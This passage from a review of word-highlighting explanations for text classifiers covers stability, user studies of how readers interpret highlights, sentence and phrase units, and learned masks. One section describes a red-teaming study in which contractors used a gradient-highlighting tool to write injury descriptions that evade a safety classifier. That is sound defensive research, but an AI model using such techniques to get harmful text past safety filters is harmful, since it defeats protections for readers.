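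How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know why a particular classifier rejected an application needs a faithful account of that classifier, and results from other seeds don't matter. But a researcher who uses highlights to argue that opinion pieces are recognisable by their connectives is making a claim about the texts. If the connectives are highlighted with only some seeds, the highlights don't support that claim, even if each one is faithful to its own classifier.

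## What do people understand from highlighted words?

Even a faithful highlight that stays the same between runs is useful only if people read it correctly. User studies measure this in different ways. Some ask people to rate an explanation, for example for how easy it is to read, and others ask people to work out the label from it. A few measure whether people do a job better with it, such as finding a classifier's mistakes. Sun calls this utility, defined as whether an explanation helps users achieve an intended goal, such as making more accurate decisions. People may like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions, so the different kinds of results need to be kept separate.

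### Random snippets can be easy to read

Jain and colleagues tested snippets from FRESH, their select-then-predict system, on people, alongside snippets from human rationales, random selection, and the 2016 model by Lei and colleagues. They took 100 texts from a task that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and 100 from MultiRC, which labels answers to questions about a passage as true or false.

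Three crowd workers saw each snippet without the rest of the text. They chose a label, then rated their confidence (1 to 4) and how easy the snippet was to read and understand (1 to 5). Accuracy in the table is the share of texts for which the majority chose the correct label.

| Snippet | Films: accuracy | Films: confidence | Films: readability | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: confidence | MultiRC: readability |
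|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationale | .99 | 3.44 | 3.82 | .87 | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| Random, contiguous | .84 | 3.18 | 3.80 | .65 | 2.85 | 3.49 |
| Random, scattered | .65 | 2.09 | 2.07 | .58 | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| Lei and colleagues, contiguous | .88 | 3.39 | 4.17 | .57 | 2.90 | 3.63 |
| Lei and colleagues, scattered | .84 | 2.97 | 2.90 | .66 | 2.45 | 2.19 |
| FRESH, contiguous | .92 | 3.31 | 3.88 | .69 | 2.78 | 3.68 |
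| FRESH, scattered | .87 | 3.23 | 3.63 | .65 | 2.60 | 2.50 |

On film reviews, random contiguous snippets were about as readable as human rationales (3.80 and 3.82). The random snippets were chosen without a classifier, so a high readability score is not evidence of faithfulness. On MultiRC, human rationales were easier to read than random contiguous snippets, and the readability of FRESH's contiguous snippets was closer to that of the random snippets than to that of the human rationales.

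Low readability isn't evidence against faithfulness either. FRESH's second classifier receives only the extracted snippet, so contiguous and scattered snippets are equally faithful to it, but on MultiRC people rated the contiguous ones 3.68 for readability and the scattered ones 2.50. The gap was much smaller on film reviews, perhaps because the highest-scoring words there were often next to each other, or because a list of opinion words is easy to understand without grammar.

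People labeled 84% of the film reviews correctly from a random contiguous snippet. These snippets were long, at 30% of the review, and reviewers usually state their opinion more than once. People did somewhat better with FRESH's contiguous snippets, labeling 92% correctly, compared with 87% for its scattered snippets. With only 100 texts, the difference between the two FRESH results could easily be chance.

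On MultiRC, contiguous snippets made people more confident without clearly making them more accurate. Excluding human rationales, confidence was between 2.78 and 2.90 for contiguous snippets and between 2.45 and 2.60 for scattered ones, but the accuracy ranges overlapped, at .57 to .69 for contiguous snippets and .58 to .66 for scattered ones. A fluent snippet may therefore make people feel they understand the text even when they can't answer the question.

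The accuracy figures also don't measure whether people understood the classifier, because Jain and colleagues compared people's answers with the correct label rather than the classifier's. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels a bad review positive because it contains the word "Oscar". Someone who sees the snippet "Oscar" and answers "positive" has correctly guessed the classifier's label, but Jain and colleagues would count the answer as wrong.

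### Long words look more important

Another problem with highlights within the full text is that people don't judge a word's importance by its colour alone. Schuff and colleagues showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from English reviews, such as "Great Service, Thanks Don." They told the workers that a model had classified each sentence as positive or negative, and that the shade of red behind each word showed its importance to the model. The workers rated how important they thought one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

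The shades were in fact random, so they were unrelated to anything else about the words. Long words, for example, were no more likely to be dark than short ones. If people had gone by colour alone, a word's length would not have affected its rating.

Schuff and colleagues analysed the 7,500 ratings with a statistical model that adds up a separate curve for each possible influence. In simplified form, it is

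$$u = \sum_k f_k(x_k) + b_{\text{person}} + b_{\text{sentence}} + \varepsilon$$

Here *u* is how important the word seems to the reader, on a continuous scale that the model estimates. Cut-off points divide this scale into the seven possible ratings. Each $x_k$ is a property such as colour or word length, and the curve $f_k$ describes its effect. The curve is flat if the property has no influence. The *b* terms allow for people who rate everything highly and for sentences that attract high ratings, and *ε* is random variation.

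Colour had by far the largest effect, so people did broadly read the highlights as intended. But several other curves weren't flat:

- Longer words got higher ratings, up to a length of about eight letters, after which the ratings fell again.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones.
- A word's rating depended on how its colour ranked among the other colours in the sentence.
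- Ratings rose over the course of the 150 sentences.

Longer words probably seem more important to readers because their coloured area is larger. In the comment about the syrup, "ailments" has eight letters and "not" has three, so if software gave them the same colour, readers would probably think "ailments" mattered more. Adding up subword scores can also favour long words, so a long word may get a higher score and then seem even more important because of its size on the screen.

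The effect of positive and negative words suggests that people confuse what matters to them with what mattered to the model. One worker rated a red full stop only 3 because they didn't see why a full stop would be important. This is a serious problem because attribution methods are supposed to show what a classifier relies on. If a classifier does rely on full stops, readers may discount the highlight that reveals it.

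However, that worker may have read the colour correctly and doubted the explanation, since the question was how important the worker thought the full stop was to the model. Such doubt would have been justified, because the colours were random. The ratings don't distinguish between misreading a highlight and disbelieving it.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, who gave 3,750 ratings for a supposed fact-checking model. The ratings again depended on word length, sentence length and the number of sentences already seen. The effect of word length levelled off at about 15 letters, perhaps because German words are longer. Capital letters also raised the ratings, which could matter because German capitalises every noun.

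A third experiment, with 60 people and 9,000 ratings, used real scores from integrated gradients. Of the influences other than colour, only word length was significant in all three experiments. The curves use an estimated scale rather than the 1-to-7 scale, so it is hard to say how often these distortions would change someone's conclusion about a classifier.

### The colours of neighbouring words

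In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether the colour of one word affects how important the word next to it seems, such as "New" beside "York". They asked the same question about one word in each of 150 sentences from Wikipedia. They analysed the answers of 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores from a real model.

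The study distinguished neighbouring words that form a phrase from those that don't. Two words counted as a phrase if they belonged to the same smallest unit in the sentence's grammar and occurred together unusually often in Wikipedia. "Ice hockey" meets both conditions, while "is a" is very common but doesn't form a unit.

With random scores, the word to the left shifted the rating towards its own importance if it formed a phrase with the rated word. For example, a dark "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important. Jacovi and colleagues call this assimilation. If the two words were unrelated, a dark word to the left made the rated word seem less important, which they call contrast. Unrelated words to the right also produced contrast, but words to the right in the same phrase had no significant effect.

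With SHAP scores, the significant effect came from the right-hand word in a phrase instead. The effect was assimilation when the rated word had a low score and contrast when it had a medium one. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that the results differ because neighbouring SHAP scores are related, unlike random scores.

The direction of the effect is therefore uncertain. The evidence for some of the separate effects is also weak. With random scores, the *p*-value was .002 for unrelated words on the left, but .038 for words on the left in the same phrase and .049 for unrelated words on the right, both just below the usual limit of .05. The effect of word length is better supported, because it appeared again in both of these experiments. Jacovi and colleagues present their result as proof that neighbouring words can influence readers in a common setting, and caution against assuming the same effects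 elsewhere.

Still, the result matters for text whose meaning depends on combinations of words. Shapley values divide the interaction in "not good" between the two words, and readers may then judge each word's share partly by the colour of the other. Both the scores and the readers' judgements of one word depend on the other word, but there is no reason to expect them to do so in the same way. Jacovi and colleagues question whether software should keep showing importance word by word.

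### Bars and corrected colours

In their third experiment, Schuff and colleagues also tried two ways to reduce the distortions. Each person saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bars.

The correction used the statistical model from the first English experiment to predict how important each word would seem to a reader, and compared this with the prediction for a reference case. It then lightened words that readers were likely to overrate and darkened those they were likely to underrate, repeating this in small steps. According to the model, the correction removed 84% of the distortion in "I remain unhappy." and all of it in "Horrible service."

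The correction worked less well with real readers. It removed the gradual rise in ratings over the experiment, but word length still distorted the ratings as strongly as before, though in a different way. Even when the correction works, it may give two words with the same score different colours, so the colours won't match the original scores.

Using bars instead of highlighting practically eliminated the effect of word length. The software drew each word's bar in a separate area, with the same space for short and long words and fixed limits of 0 and 1. Schuff and colleagues had also expected the fixed limits to stop readers from judging each word relative to the others in the sentence, but readers still did. Most of the other distortions also remained.

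Bars are probably the better choice for short texts, since they solve one problem without changing the scores. In a review of several hundred words, a bar for every word would take up a lot of space and make the text harder to follow. The experiments used short sentences, so they don't show whether bars are also better for long documents.

### What people say about highlights

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for a system that identifies fake reviews, the vast majority of participants judged word highlighting negatively, though a few thought it could save time. Participants suggested highlighting fewer words and adding notes on why those words mattered.

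Their comments also show that people easily confuse two kinds of explanation. Some participants read the highlights as a guide to what was suspicious about the review, and others as an account of how the system reached its decision. Many read them as both, which is a mistake if the classifier relies on a shortcut such as the word "The".

Adding a note could help, but only if the note is accurate. An attribution method can show that "amazing" raised the score for "fake" by .12, but not that the classifier treats exaggerated praise as a sign of deception, which is the sort of reason participants seem to want. Software that writes such a note has to get the reason from somewhere else, so the note could be more plausible than the highlight without being any more faithful.

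User studies also commonly measure trust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw a classifier's label for a passage from a history or computer science textbook, along with the five words that had contributed most to the label, in order. The classifier, a Naive Bayes model, was right 80% of the time. Naive Bayes adds up a separate contribution from each word, so a list of the top five words can be exact.

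This setting is useful for studying how people react to explanations because the method itself introduces little error. But perceived accuracy and trust are opinions about the classifier. Someone may correctly estimate that four out of five labels are right without being able to tell which ones are wrong. If an explanation raises trust in right and wrong labels equally, it hasn't helped that person decide when to rely on the classifier.

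### Faster decisions and more agreement

Some studies measure decisions directly. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which a model helped people judge texts. It estimates how much an explanation could add to what people can work out without it, then looks at how much their accuracy changed. For sentiment, nearly every type of explanation could add almost nothing, and the analysis would have predicted before the experiment that they wouldn't help.

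Someone reading a film review already sees the word "boring" and knows what it means, so highlighting it provides no new evidence about the reviewer's opinion. The highlight could be quite informative about the classifier and still not help the person judge the review.

Highlights can also save time. *HoT* (2025) tested them on answers that language models wrote to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions. The models marked the facts they were supposedly using, so these highlights weren't attribution scores. People judged whether each of 120 answers was correct, with or without the highlights. They decided about 15 seconds faster with highlights, but were more likely to judge an answer correct.

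If highlights lead people to accept more of a model's answers, people's accuracy can rise or fall, depending on how often the model is right. Suppose that people accept 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones without highlights, and 90% and 50% with them. If 90% of the model's answers are right, people's accuracy rises from 79% to 86%. If only half are right, it falls from 75% to 70%. In both cases, people catch fewer of the wrong answers, 50% instead of 70%.

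*HoT* estimates that its highlights would improve people's accuracy over a whole dataset, including right and wrong answers. That could justify using highlights for routine work with an accurate model, but not for finding the model's mistakes. *HoT* also cites a 2019 study by Ramírez and colleagues, in which good highlights reduced the time and effort people needed for classification tasks, while poor ones made people less accurate.

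Written explanations can have a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on a model's predictions when they also saw an explanation, but their decisions didn't become more accurate. Much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions. This part of the analysis was exploratory and didn't involve highlights. Still, it shows why a study should report results separately for right and wrong predictions, since overall accuracy can stay the same while people get worse at noticing errors.

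### Finding a classifier's mistakes

The best evidence that highlights can be useful comes from people who were trying to fool a classifier. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to detect when the next sentence of a story describes an injury to a character, so that it could block the sentence before a reader saw it. On ordinary test data, it missed 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences but rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. Finding more misses by testing random texts would have taken a very long time.

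Ziegler and colleagues paid contractors to write texts describing injuries that the classifier would label safe. In one text that fooled the classifier, a character insists on being fine, someone tells the character to look at their hand, and the last line reveals that the character has only one hand remaining. The text describes a serious injury without words such as "blood" or "wound".

The contractors' tool highlighted in yellow the tokens most likely to affect the classifier's output, as measured by gradient length. They could also click on any token to see plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the classifier's injury score. After changing a word, they could see the new score and try again.

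A smaller experiment compared how long participants took to find one mistake with and without the tool. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| Retrained on earlier mistakes | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The tool cut the time by 35% for the original classifier and by about 41% for the retrained one, and the contractors said the task was much more frustrating without it. Their work produced a list of actual mistakes, rather than ratings or guesses at the label, and Ziegler and colleagues could use that list to retrain the classifier.

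Gradients also suit this job because the contractors wanted to know which words to change. They could test every idea immediately by rerunning the classifier, so a highlight on the wrong word wasted a little time but didn't leave them with a false belief about the classifier. Someone who reads a highlight as the reason for a medical or legal decision usually has no such check.

However, the experiment doesn't show how much the highlights contributed, because the contractors had either both features or neither. The list of replacements is powerful by itself, since it shows which new words would lower the score and ranks them. The highlights may have saved a lot of time by showing where to click first, or they may have added almost nothing. Ziegler and colleagues call for future work on the relative effectiveness of different tools.

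The user's skill also mattered. The contractors tended to produce borderline cases, particularly against the retrained classifiers. The researchers used the same tool with different strategies and found clearer failures, including direct injuries. Redwood Research, the organisation behind the project, later wrote that it had originally hoped for a system that never produced an injurious sentence as far as anyone could tell. The project fell well short of that. Redwood added that a successful system would also have let the team test which parts of its approach mattered most.

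A follow-up could measure the value of the highlights by giving every contractor the list of replacements and varying only the highlighting. One group would see no highlights, another would see the gradient-based ones, and a third would see the same number of randomly chosen words highlighted in yellow. The third group is important because any highlight might help people concentrate on one part of a text at a time. If the random highlights worked as well as the gradient-based ones, the attribution scores would have contributed nothing.

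## Do longer units or learned masks give better explanations?

Highlights made of separate words can be hard to read, vary between runs and miss effects that depend on several words together. Some methods instead score longer pieces of text, such as phrases or sentences. Others train a mask, which is a list of values between 0 and 1 that reduces the influence of unimportant words, with an objective that favors keeping unbroken passages. Both approaches usually make highlights easier to read, but they can make it harder to tell which words the classifier used.

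### Summing word scores or removing whole sentences

Zafar and colleagues compare two ways to score a sentence. The first scores every token and adds up the scores within each sentence. The second treats each sentence as one player in the Shapley calculation and keeps or removes it whole. Summing works for any method with completeness, including integrated gradients. Removing sentences works only for methods that alter the text and rerun the classifier, such as SHAP and LIME.

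Summing and removal give the same scores if the classifier adds up a separate contribution from each sentence. They can differ when sentences interact, for the same reason as with the pieces of "ailments". If the classifier needs words from two sentences together, summing gives a higher score to the sentence with more of those words, while removal gives both the same score.

Testing every combination of kept and removed units also takes far less computation when the units are sentences rather than tokens. A text of 200 tokens has $2^{200}$ combinations, a number with 61 digits. If the same text has 10 sentences, it has only $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Zafar and colleagues allowed SHAP 2,048 runs of the classifier plus two for each unit. That gives 2,448 runs for the 200 tokens, which cover a tiny fraction of the combinations, and 2,068 for the 10 sentences, which are enough to try every combination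 and calculate the Shapley values exactly.

*On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2023) also argues that removing single words leaves too many combinations to explore. It adds that the altered texts are off-distribution for BERT-based classifiers, and that removing whole sentences instead reduces both problems. Sentence-based explanations had much better fidelity on a benchmark classification task. Removing a sentence can still damage a text, for example by leaving an "it" that no longer refers to anything, but the remaining sentences are grammatical.

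### Are highlighted sentences more stable?

Zafar and colleagues repeated their earlier stability tests with sentences as well as words. They trained four transformers on each of three datasets (film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles), giving 12 settings. They again compared the top 25% of units, this time using SHAP with whole-sentence removal. Between two equivalent trained classifiers, sentences had a higher overlap than words in all eight film and medical settings. Words were more stable in all four Wikipedia settings, by 4 to 25 percentage points.

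For BERT on film reviews, the two classifiers had exactly the same top sentences in 53% of reviews, but never exactly the same top words. However, exact agreement is much easier to reach with sentences, because an average review has only 10 of them and the top quarter is two or three. Two lists of two sentences can have an overlap of only 0, .33 or 1, while lists of 50 words can have dozens of possible overlaps.

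The small number of sentences may also affect the comparison between trained and untrained classifiers, where a low overlap is the better result. For BERT on film reviews, the two classifiers had no top sentence in common in 49% of reviews and no top word in common in 8%. But two random selections of two sentences from the same ten have nothing in common 62% of the time, and with three sentences the figure is 29%. Much of the difference between 49% and 8% could therefore come from the length of the lists.

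An average Wikipedia article has 117 sentences, so the top quarter contains about 29 and the overlap can take many more values. This may be one reason sentences lost their advantage there. Another may be that $2^{117}$ versions are too many to try, so the scores again depend on a small sample.

The results also depend on the attribution method. In the untrained comparison, sentences did better than words in 10 of the 12 settings with SHAP, but worse in 10 of the 12 with integrated gradients.

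The strongest evidence for using sentences instead of words comes from rerunning SHAP on the same classifier and text. Zafar and colleagues ran it ten times on each text. When they scored sentences by removing them, the top sentences overlapped more between runs than the top words did in all 12 settings, by 62 to 67 percentage points for film reviews and 12 to 36 for Wikipedia articles. But sentences were less stable than words in 8 settings, and more stable in only 3, when they scored each sentence by summing its token scores.

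Summing word scores over a sentence can make the noise worse because it also adds up the words' errors. Suppose a sentence has 20 words, and only one of them affects the classifier, with a score of .20. If each word's score has an independent standard error of .03, the sum is still about .20, but its standard error rises to .03 × √20, or about .13, because the other 19 words add only noise. Highlighting whole sentences by their summed scores therefore looks tidier but doesn't make the scores more reliable.

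*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* found that removing whole words made attributions more consistent between classifiers when the task was to recognise a spoken command, which depends on particular words. It didn't reliably help when the task was to identify the speaker or the speaker's gender, since the evidence for those is spread over the whole recording. If text behaves similarly, scoring by sentence should help most when a few sentences contain the evidence, and least when the classifier responds to a quality such as overall style. The promotional tone of a Wikipedia article may be closer to overall style.

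### Do highlighted sentences help readers?

Zafar and colleagues also asked crowd workers to label film reviews as positive or negative and Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. Each person labelled 50 texts with highlighted words, highlighted sentences or no highlights, under the 10% limit described earlier. The times in the table are averages per text.

| What people saw | Films: accuracy | Films: time | Wikipedia: accuracy | Wikipedia: time |
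|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | .87 | 42 s | .62 | 46 s |
| Highlighted words | .80 | 42 s | .61 | 63 s |
| Highlighted sentences | .84 | 42 s | .65 | 41 s |

Sentences did better than words on both tasks, but on film reviews people were most accurate with no highlights. Zafar and colleagues suggest that highlights may help only when the task is difficult, as it was for the Wikipedia articles.

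The evidence for sentences over words is weaker than the paper's wording implies. The paper calls sentence highlights significantly more effective, but neither direct comparison met the paper's own threshold for significance. Because the analysis allowed for three pairwise comparisons, a *p*-value had to be below .017 instead of the usual .05. The *p*-value for words against sentences was .03 on film reviews and .10 on Wikipedia articles. The three groups differed significantly on film reviews (*p* = .001), but probably mainly because of the gap between .87 without highlights and .80 with highlighted words. On Wikipedia articles, the three groups didn't differ significantly (*p* = .19).

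Even these *p*-values may be too low, because the tests treat all 2,150 answers about film reviews and 1,950 about Wikipedia articles as independent. Each person gave 50 answers, so the answers came from only about 43 people for the film reviews and 39 for the Wikipedia articles, and one careless or skilled person affects 50 answers.

The difference in time on Wikipedia articles is large, at 22 seconds per text, but times varied widely between people and the paper doesn't report a statistical test of the difference. Zafar and colleagues also combine accuracy and speed into one measure, how much information a person's answers give per second about the correct labels. It averaged .0018 bits per second with sentences and .0007 with words. The standard deviations, .0017 and .0012, are about as large as the averages.

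Like the experiment with the contractors' tool, the study had no group with random highlights. Its results give some reason to prefer highlighting sentences, but without that group they don't show that the sentence scores helped.

### A sentence can hide the word that mattered

Longer units also make it harder to find flaws in a classifier. In the comment "The syrup did not cure my ailments.", classifier A relied on "did not cure my ailments" and classifier B relied on "The" and the full stop. A method that scores whole sentences treats the comment as a single unit and gives it the whole score for both classifiers. Both highlights are faithful and easy to read, but they don't show that B relies on a shortcut.

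A sentence can also look unimportant because its parts cancel out. Suppose one part of "The syrup tasted lovely but did not cure my ailments" lowers the classifier's score for "did not help" by .4 and another raises it by .4. If the parts don't interact, the sentence gets an attribution of 0 and has no colour, although both parts strongly affected the classifier's score.

Deletion tests show how much precision is lost by using sentences instead of words. Zafar and colleagues removed words or sentences in order of their SHAP scores until the classifier changed its label. For BERT, they had to remove an average of 15% of the text with words and 61% with sentences on film reviews, 25% and 55% on medical abstracts, and 38% and 57% on Wikipedia articles. Influential words were spread over the whole text, so they had to remove nearly every sentence that contained one.

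Some of this difference is unavoidable, because removing a sentence also removes words that had no influence. The results are more useful for comparing the two ways of scoring sentences. In all 12 settings, scoring sentences by removing them whole ranked them better than summing their token scores. On film reviews with BERT, for example, the label changed after 61% of the text was removed instead of 68%.

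Sentence scores are therefore good for finding a relevant passage in a long document, but finding a shortcut also requires the scores of the words in that passage.

### Grammatical phrases

Phrases are a compromise between words and sentences. They can keep "not" with "good" without including the rest of the sentence. If the software scores "not good" as one unit, the phrase gets −2, the full difference between the classifier's score for it and for an empty text. The software no longer has to divide the interaction of −3.5 between the two words. However, the −2 doesn't show that the words interacted, because two mildly negative words could get the same score as a phrase.

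Scoring phrases requires a way to decide where they begin and end. *GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) uses a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The parser groups words into phrases, and phrases into longer phrases, until the whole sentence is one unit. GrammarSHAP then runs Kernel SHAP at each level, masking all the words of a phrase together. Readers can see how the scores change from single words up to the whole sentence.

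Grammatical units don't always match units of meaning. In a standard analysis of "The syrup did not cure my ailments", "cure my ailments" is a phrase, and "not" appears only in the larger phrase "did not cure my ailments". Highlighting the smaller phrase could therefore still separate "cure my ailments" from "not".

GrammarSHAP took 183 seconds per text on a laptop, while running Kernel SHAP on single words and adding up the scores for each phrase took 3,554 seconds. PartitionSHAP, a method from the SHAP software that repeatedly groups the text in pairs, took 2 seconds. We can't conclude from GrammarSHAP's advantage over Kernel SHAP that phrases are quicker to score, because GrammarSHAP also fills gaps with the mask symbol instead of words from sample texts. Mosca and colleagues report that this change alone made their method 60 times faster. It also stopped the separator between text segments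 from getting high scores. The separator had scored highly because inserting one from a sample text changed the apparent length of the sentence.

Mosca and colleagues compared the explanations by eye. In a review with both praise and criticism, GrammarSHAP coloured phrases for and against the label, while the summed word scores showed only phrases in favour of it. PartitionSHAP's groups were too coarse to separate praise from criticism within a sentence. These examples are encouraging, but the study did not run deletion tests or test the explanations with readers, and it measured running times on only 20 texts.

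### Letting the user choose the pieces

A person may know better than a parser which words belong together. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users divide a text themselves. They start with words, sentences or paragraphs, then select any passage they want to score separately. The tool runs Kernel SHAP on the resulting pieces.

In the main example, GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer. The restaurant's only dish was steak tartare, and the customer didn't like raw meat. The model correctly advised against it. When the units were sentences, the two most important ones contained these facts along with other information. The user then made passages such as "signature" and "only dish" separate units, and according to the new scores, these had contributed strongly.

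The tool also reports a fidelity score, based on how quickly the model's answer changes as the highest-scoring pieces are removed and how quickly the original answer returns as they are added back. In the example, the score rose from .77 to .96. A rise is expected because smaller pieces let the test remove the important words without the unimportant ones around them. Boyle and colleagues also point out that the check is partly circular, since both the explanation and the fidelity score come from removing text.

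In a small study, ten people used the tool to create explanations. Four people with experience in machine learning then compared these with explanations from two automatic methods, PartitionSHAP and MExGen. Asked which explanation best informed them of the model's logic, they chose the user-made one in 64% of cases, MExGen's in 28% and PartitionSHAP's in 8%. Each of the four made ten choices, so the percentages are based on about 40 judgements. Their answers don't show whether the chosen explanations really did inform them of the model's logic.

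Users who choose the pieces can also find what they expect. Someone who believes the model relied on "only dish" can isolate those words and will probably get a score that seems to confirm this, while a shortcut elsewhere stays hidden inside a larger piece. Scoring every word once before grouping any of them would be safer, but it takes a lot of computation for long texts. MExGen saves time by scoring large units first and dividing only the highest-scoring one. As Boyle and colleagues note, it can then miss important words in the units it didn't divide.

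### Scoring pairs of spans

Longer units keep neighbouring words together, but a decision can also depend on two passages that are far apart. Some methods therefore score pairs of units, so an interaction such as the −3.5 in "not good" gets its own score. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units. A text of 200 tokens has 19,900 pairs, while 10 sentences have 45.

Pairs of single words can also be hard to make sense of. Sun describes a method that finds span interactions, which are links between two passages of consecutive words. The software first builds a network of interactions between tokens, then groups strongly connected tokens into passages. In a fact-checking example, the evidence describes riots in "Los Angeles County", and the claim refers to "the most populous county in the USA". A span interaction can connect these two phrases, so that a reader sees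 which part of the evidence the model matched with which part of the claim.

In a 2025 paper included in Sun's thesis, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein compared single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans. Pairs of spans did best on most of the properties they tested. But they found a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotations, so the pairs that best matched the annotations weren't always the ones whose removal affected the model most.

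This kind of explanation suits tasks with two inputs, such as a claim and its evidence. A film review is a single text, and lines drawn between many pairs of its passages could soon become harder to read than coloured words.

### Masks that prefer unbroken passages

All of these methods need units defined in advance, whereas a learned mask can find its own. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) train a second network, the explainer, to give every token a value between 0 and 1. They multiply each token's embedding by its value before passing it to the classifier, which doesn't change. For example, a value of 0.25 shrinks an embedding that begins (2, −1) to one that begins (0.5, −0.25). The numbers keep their proportions, so the token keeps its meaning but should have less influence.

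Training rewards the explainer for four things:

- The classifier still finds the correct label when it receives the masked text.
- The classifier becomes uncertain when the mask is inverted, so that only the supposedly unimportant tokens remain.
- The mask keeps only a limited share of the text.
- Neighbouring tokens have similar values.

The last of these is a penalty on the differences between neighbours. With $m_i$ for the mask value of token *i* and *Z* for the number of tokens, it is

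$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i |m_i - m_{i+1}|$$

This penalty adapts the earlier one on gaps in a rationale to values between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier relies on "not", "cure" and "ailments" but ignores "my", and the mask gives the words in "not cure my ailments" the values .9, .9, .1 and .9. The differences between neighbouring values add up to 1.6. Raising the value for "my" to .9 reduces this total to 0.

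Keeping more of "my" raises the penalty on the size of the mask by .8/*Z* but lowers the smoothness penalty by 1.6/*Z*. Berman and colleagues give both penalties the same weight, so highlighting "my" lowers the total, even though the classifier doesn't use it. With a gap of two unimportant words, the two changes would cancel out, and with a longer gap, highlighting the words would raise the total. Filling short gaps makes the passage readable, but an unbroken highlight isn't evidence that the classifier used every word in it.

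### What happens when a soft mask becomes a highlight

Berman and colleagues tested their method on DNA, using a transformer that classifies the organism a sequence comes from into one of four superkingdoms (such as bacteria or viruses), one of 55 phyla and one of 1,878 genera. Each sequence has 250 tokens of six letters. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of each category's accuracy, so common categories don't dominate.

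| What the classifier received | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.05% | 97.39% | 71.67% |
| Soft mask | 98.39% | 95.51% | 69.88% |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.42% | 52.60% | 40.86% |
| Soft mask, inverted | 46.70% | 28.21% | 5.71% |
| Rounded mask, inverted | 44.85% | 26.20% | 4.92% |

Accuracy hardly fell with soft masks. Inverting the masks gave much worse results, so the explainer had found tokens that mattered. But rounding the mask values to 0 or 1 cut accuracy on superkingdoms from 98.39% to 76.42%, even though the rounded masks kept about two thirds of the tokens.

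This matters because a highlight or snippet usually has to either include a token or leave it out. The classifier seems to have used what was left of tokens with mask values below .5, which look unimportant after rounding. Transformers also typically rescale each token's numbers between layers, which could partly undo the shrinking and give a token more influence than its mask value suggests. The sharp drop may also have occurred because a sequence with a third of its tokens blanked out is unlike the classifier's training data. Berman and colleagues checked this by classifying the kept passages separately, without blanks, and averaging the results. Accuracy on superkingdoms was 69.98%, so removing the blanks didn't restore it.

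The soft masks weren't very selective either. Their average value was .73, so a display that used them directly would colour most of the sequence. Rounding them left an average of 3.35 passages per sequence, with an average length of 51 tokens. That is less fragmented than the LIME explanation Berman and colleagues show for comparison, which has small coloured pieces all over the sequence. They describe their masks as much more interpretable, but no readers tested this, and readability means something different for DNA than for English sentences.

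The method's speed is a clearer advantage. Training the explainer took 15 hours and 40 minutes, and it then produced masks for 103,638 sequences in 20 minutes. LIME needed 26 seconds per sequence at each level of classification, so running it on the whole set one sequence at a time would take about three months.

### Smooth masks on film reviews

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, developed a method called MaRC that they did test on text. It doesn't train an explainer. Instead, it searches for the best mask for each text separately, mixing the embedding *x* of each word with that of an uninformative padding token *b*:

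$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)b$$

The search looks for mask values *λ* that keep the label likely when the classifier receives the selected words, make it unlikely when the classifier receives the rest, and select as little text as possible. To favour longer passages, each word's weight also influences its neighbours. The mask value for word *j* is

$$\lambda_j = \text{sigmoid}\left(\sum_i w_i\, e^{-(i-j)^2/\sigma_i}\right)$$

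Here $w_i$ is the weight of word $i$, $\sigma_i$ sets how far its influence reaches, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If "not" has a weight of 4 and a $\sigma$ of 2, it adds about 2.4 to the totals for "did" and "cure", and 0.5 to those for "syrup" and "my". With a $\sigma$ of 0.2, it adds only 0.03 to its immediate neighbours. The search objective rewards large values of $\sigma$, but the search can still choose a small one where a sharp boundary explains the classifier better.

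Brinner and Zarrieß give a reason besides readability for including neighbouring words. The word "good" supports a positive label only if "not" doesn't come before it, so the classifier needs to check the context. This is a fair point about how a good classifier should work, but some classifiers may ignore the context, and a method that favours long passages will tend to highlight it anyway.

The table compares MaRC with other methods on film reviews with a BERT classifier. Span agreement measures how well the highlighted passages match the ones people marked, counting a match only if the overlap is above .5. Comprehensiveness is averaged over cut-offs from 5% to 95% of the text. Higher scores are better on both measures.

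| Method | Span agreement | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| MaRC | .163 | .518 |
| MaRC without the reward for smoothness | .091 | .535 |
| Occlusion | .125 | .415 |
| LIME | .076 | .496 |
| Shapley values | .079 | .728 |

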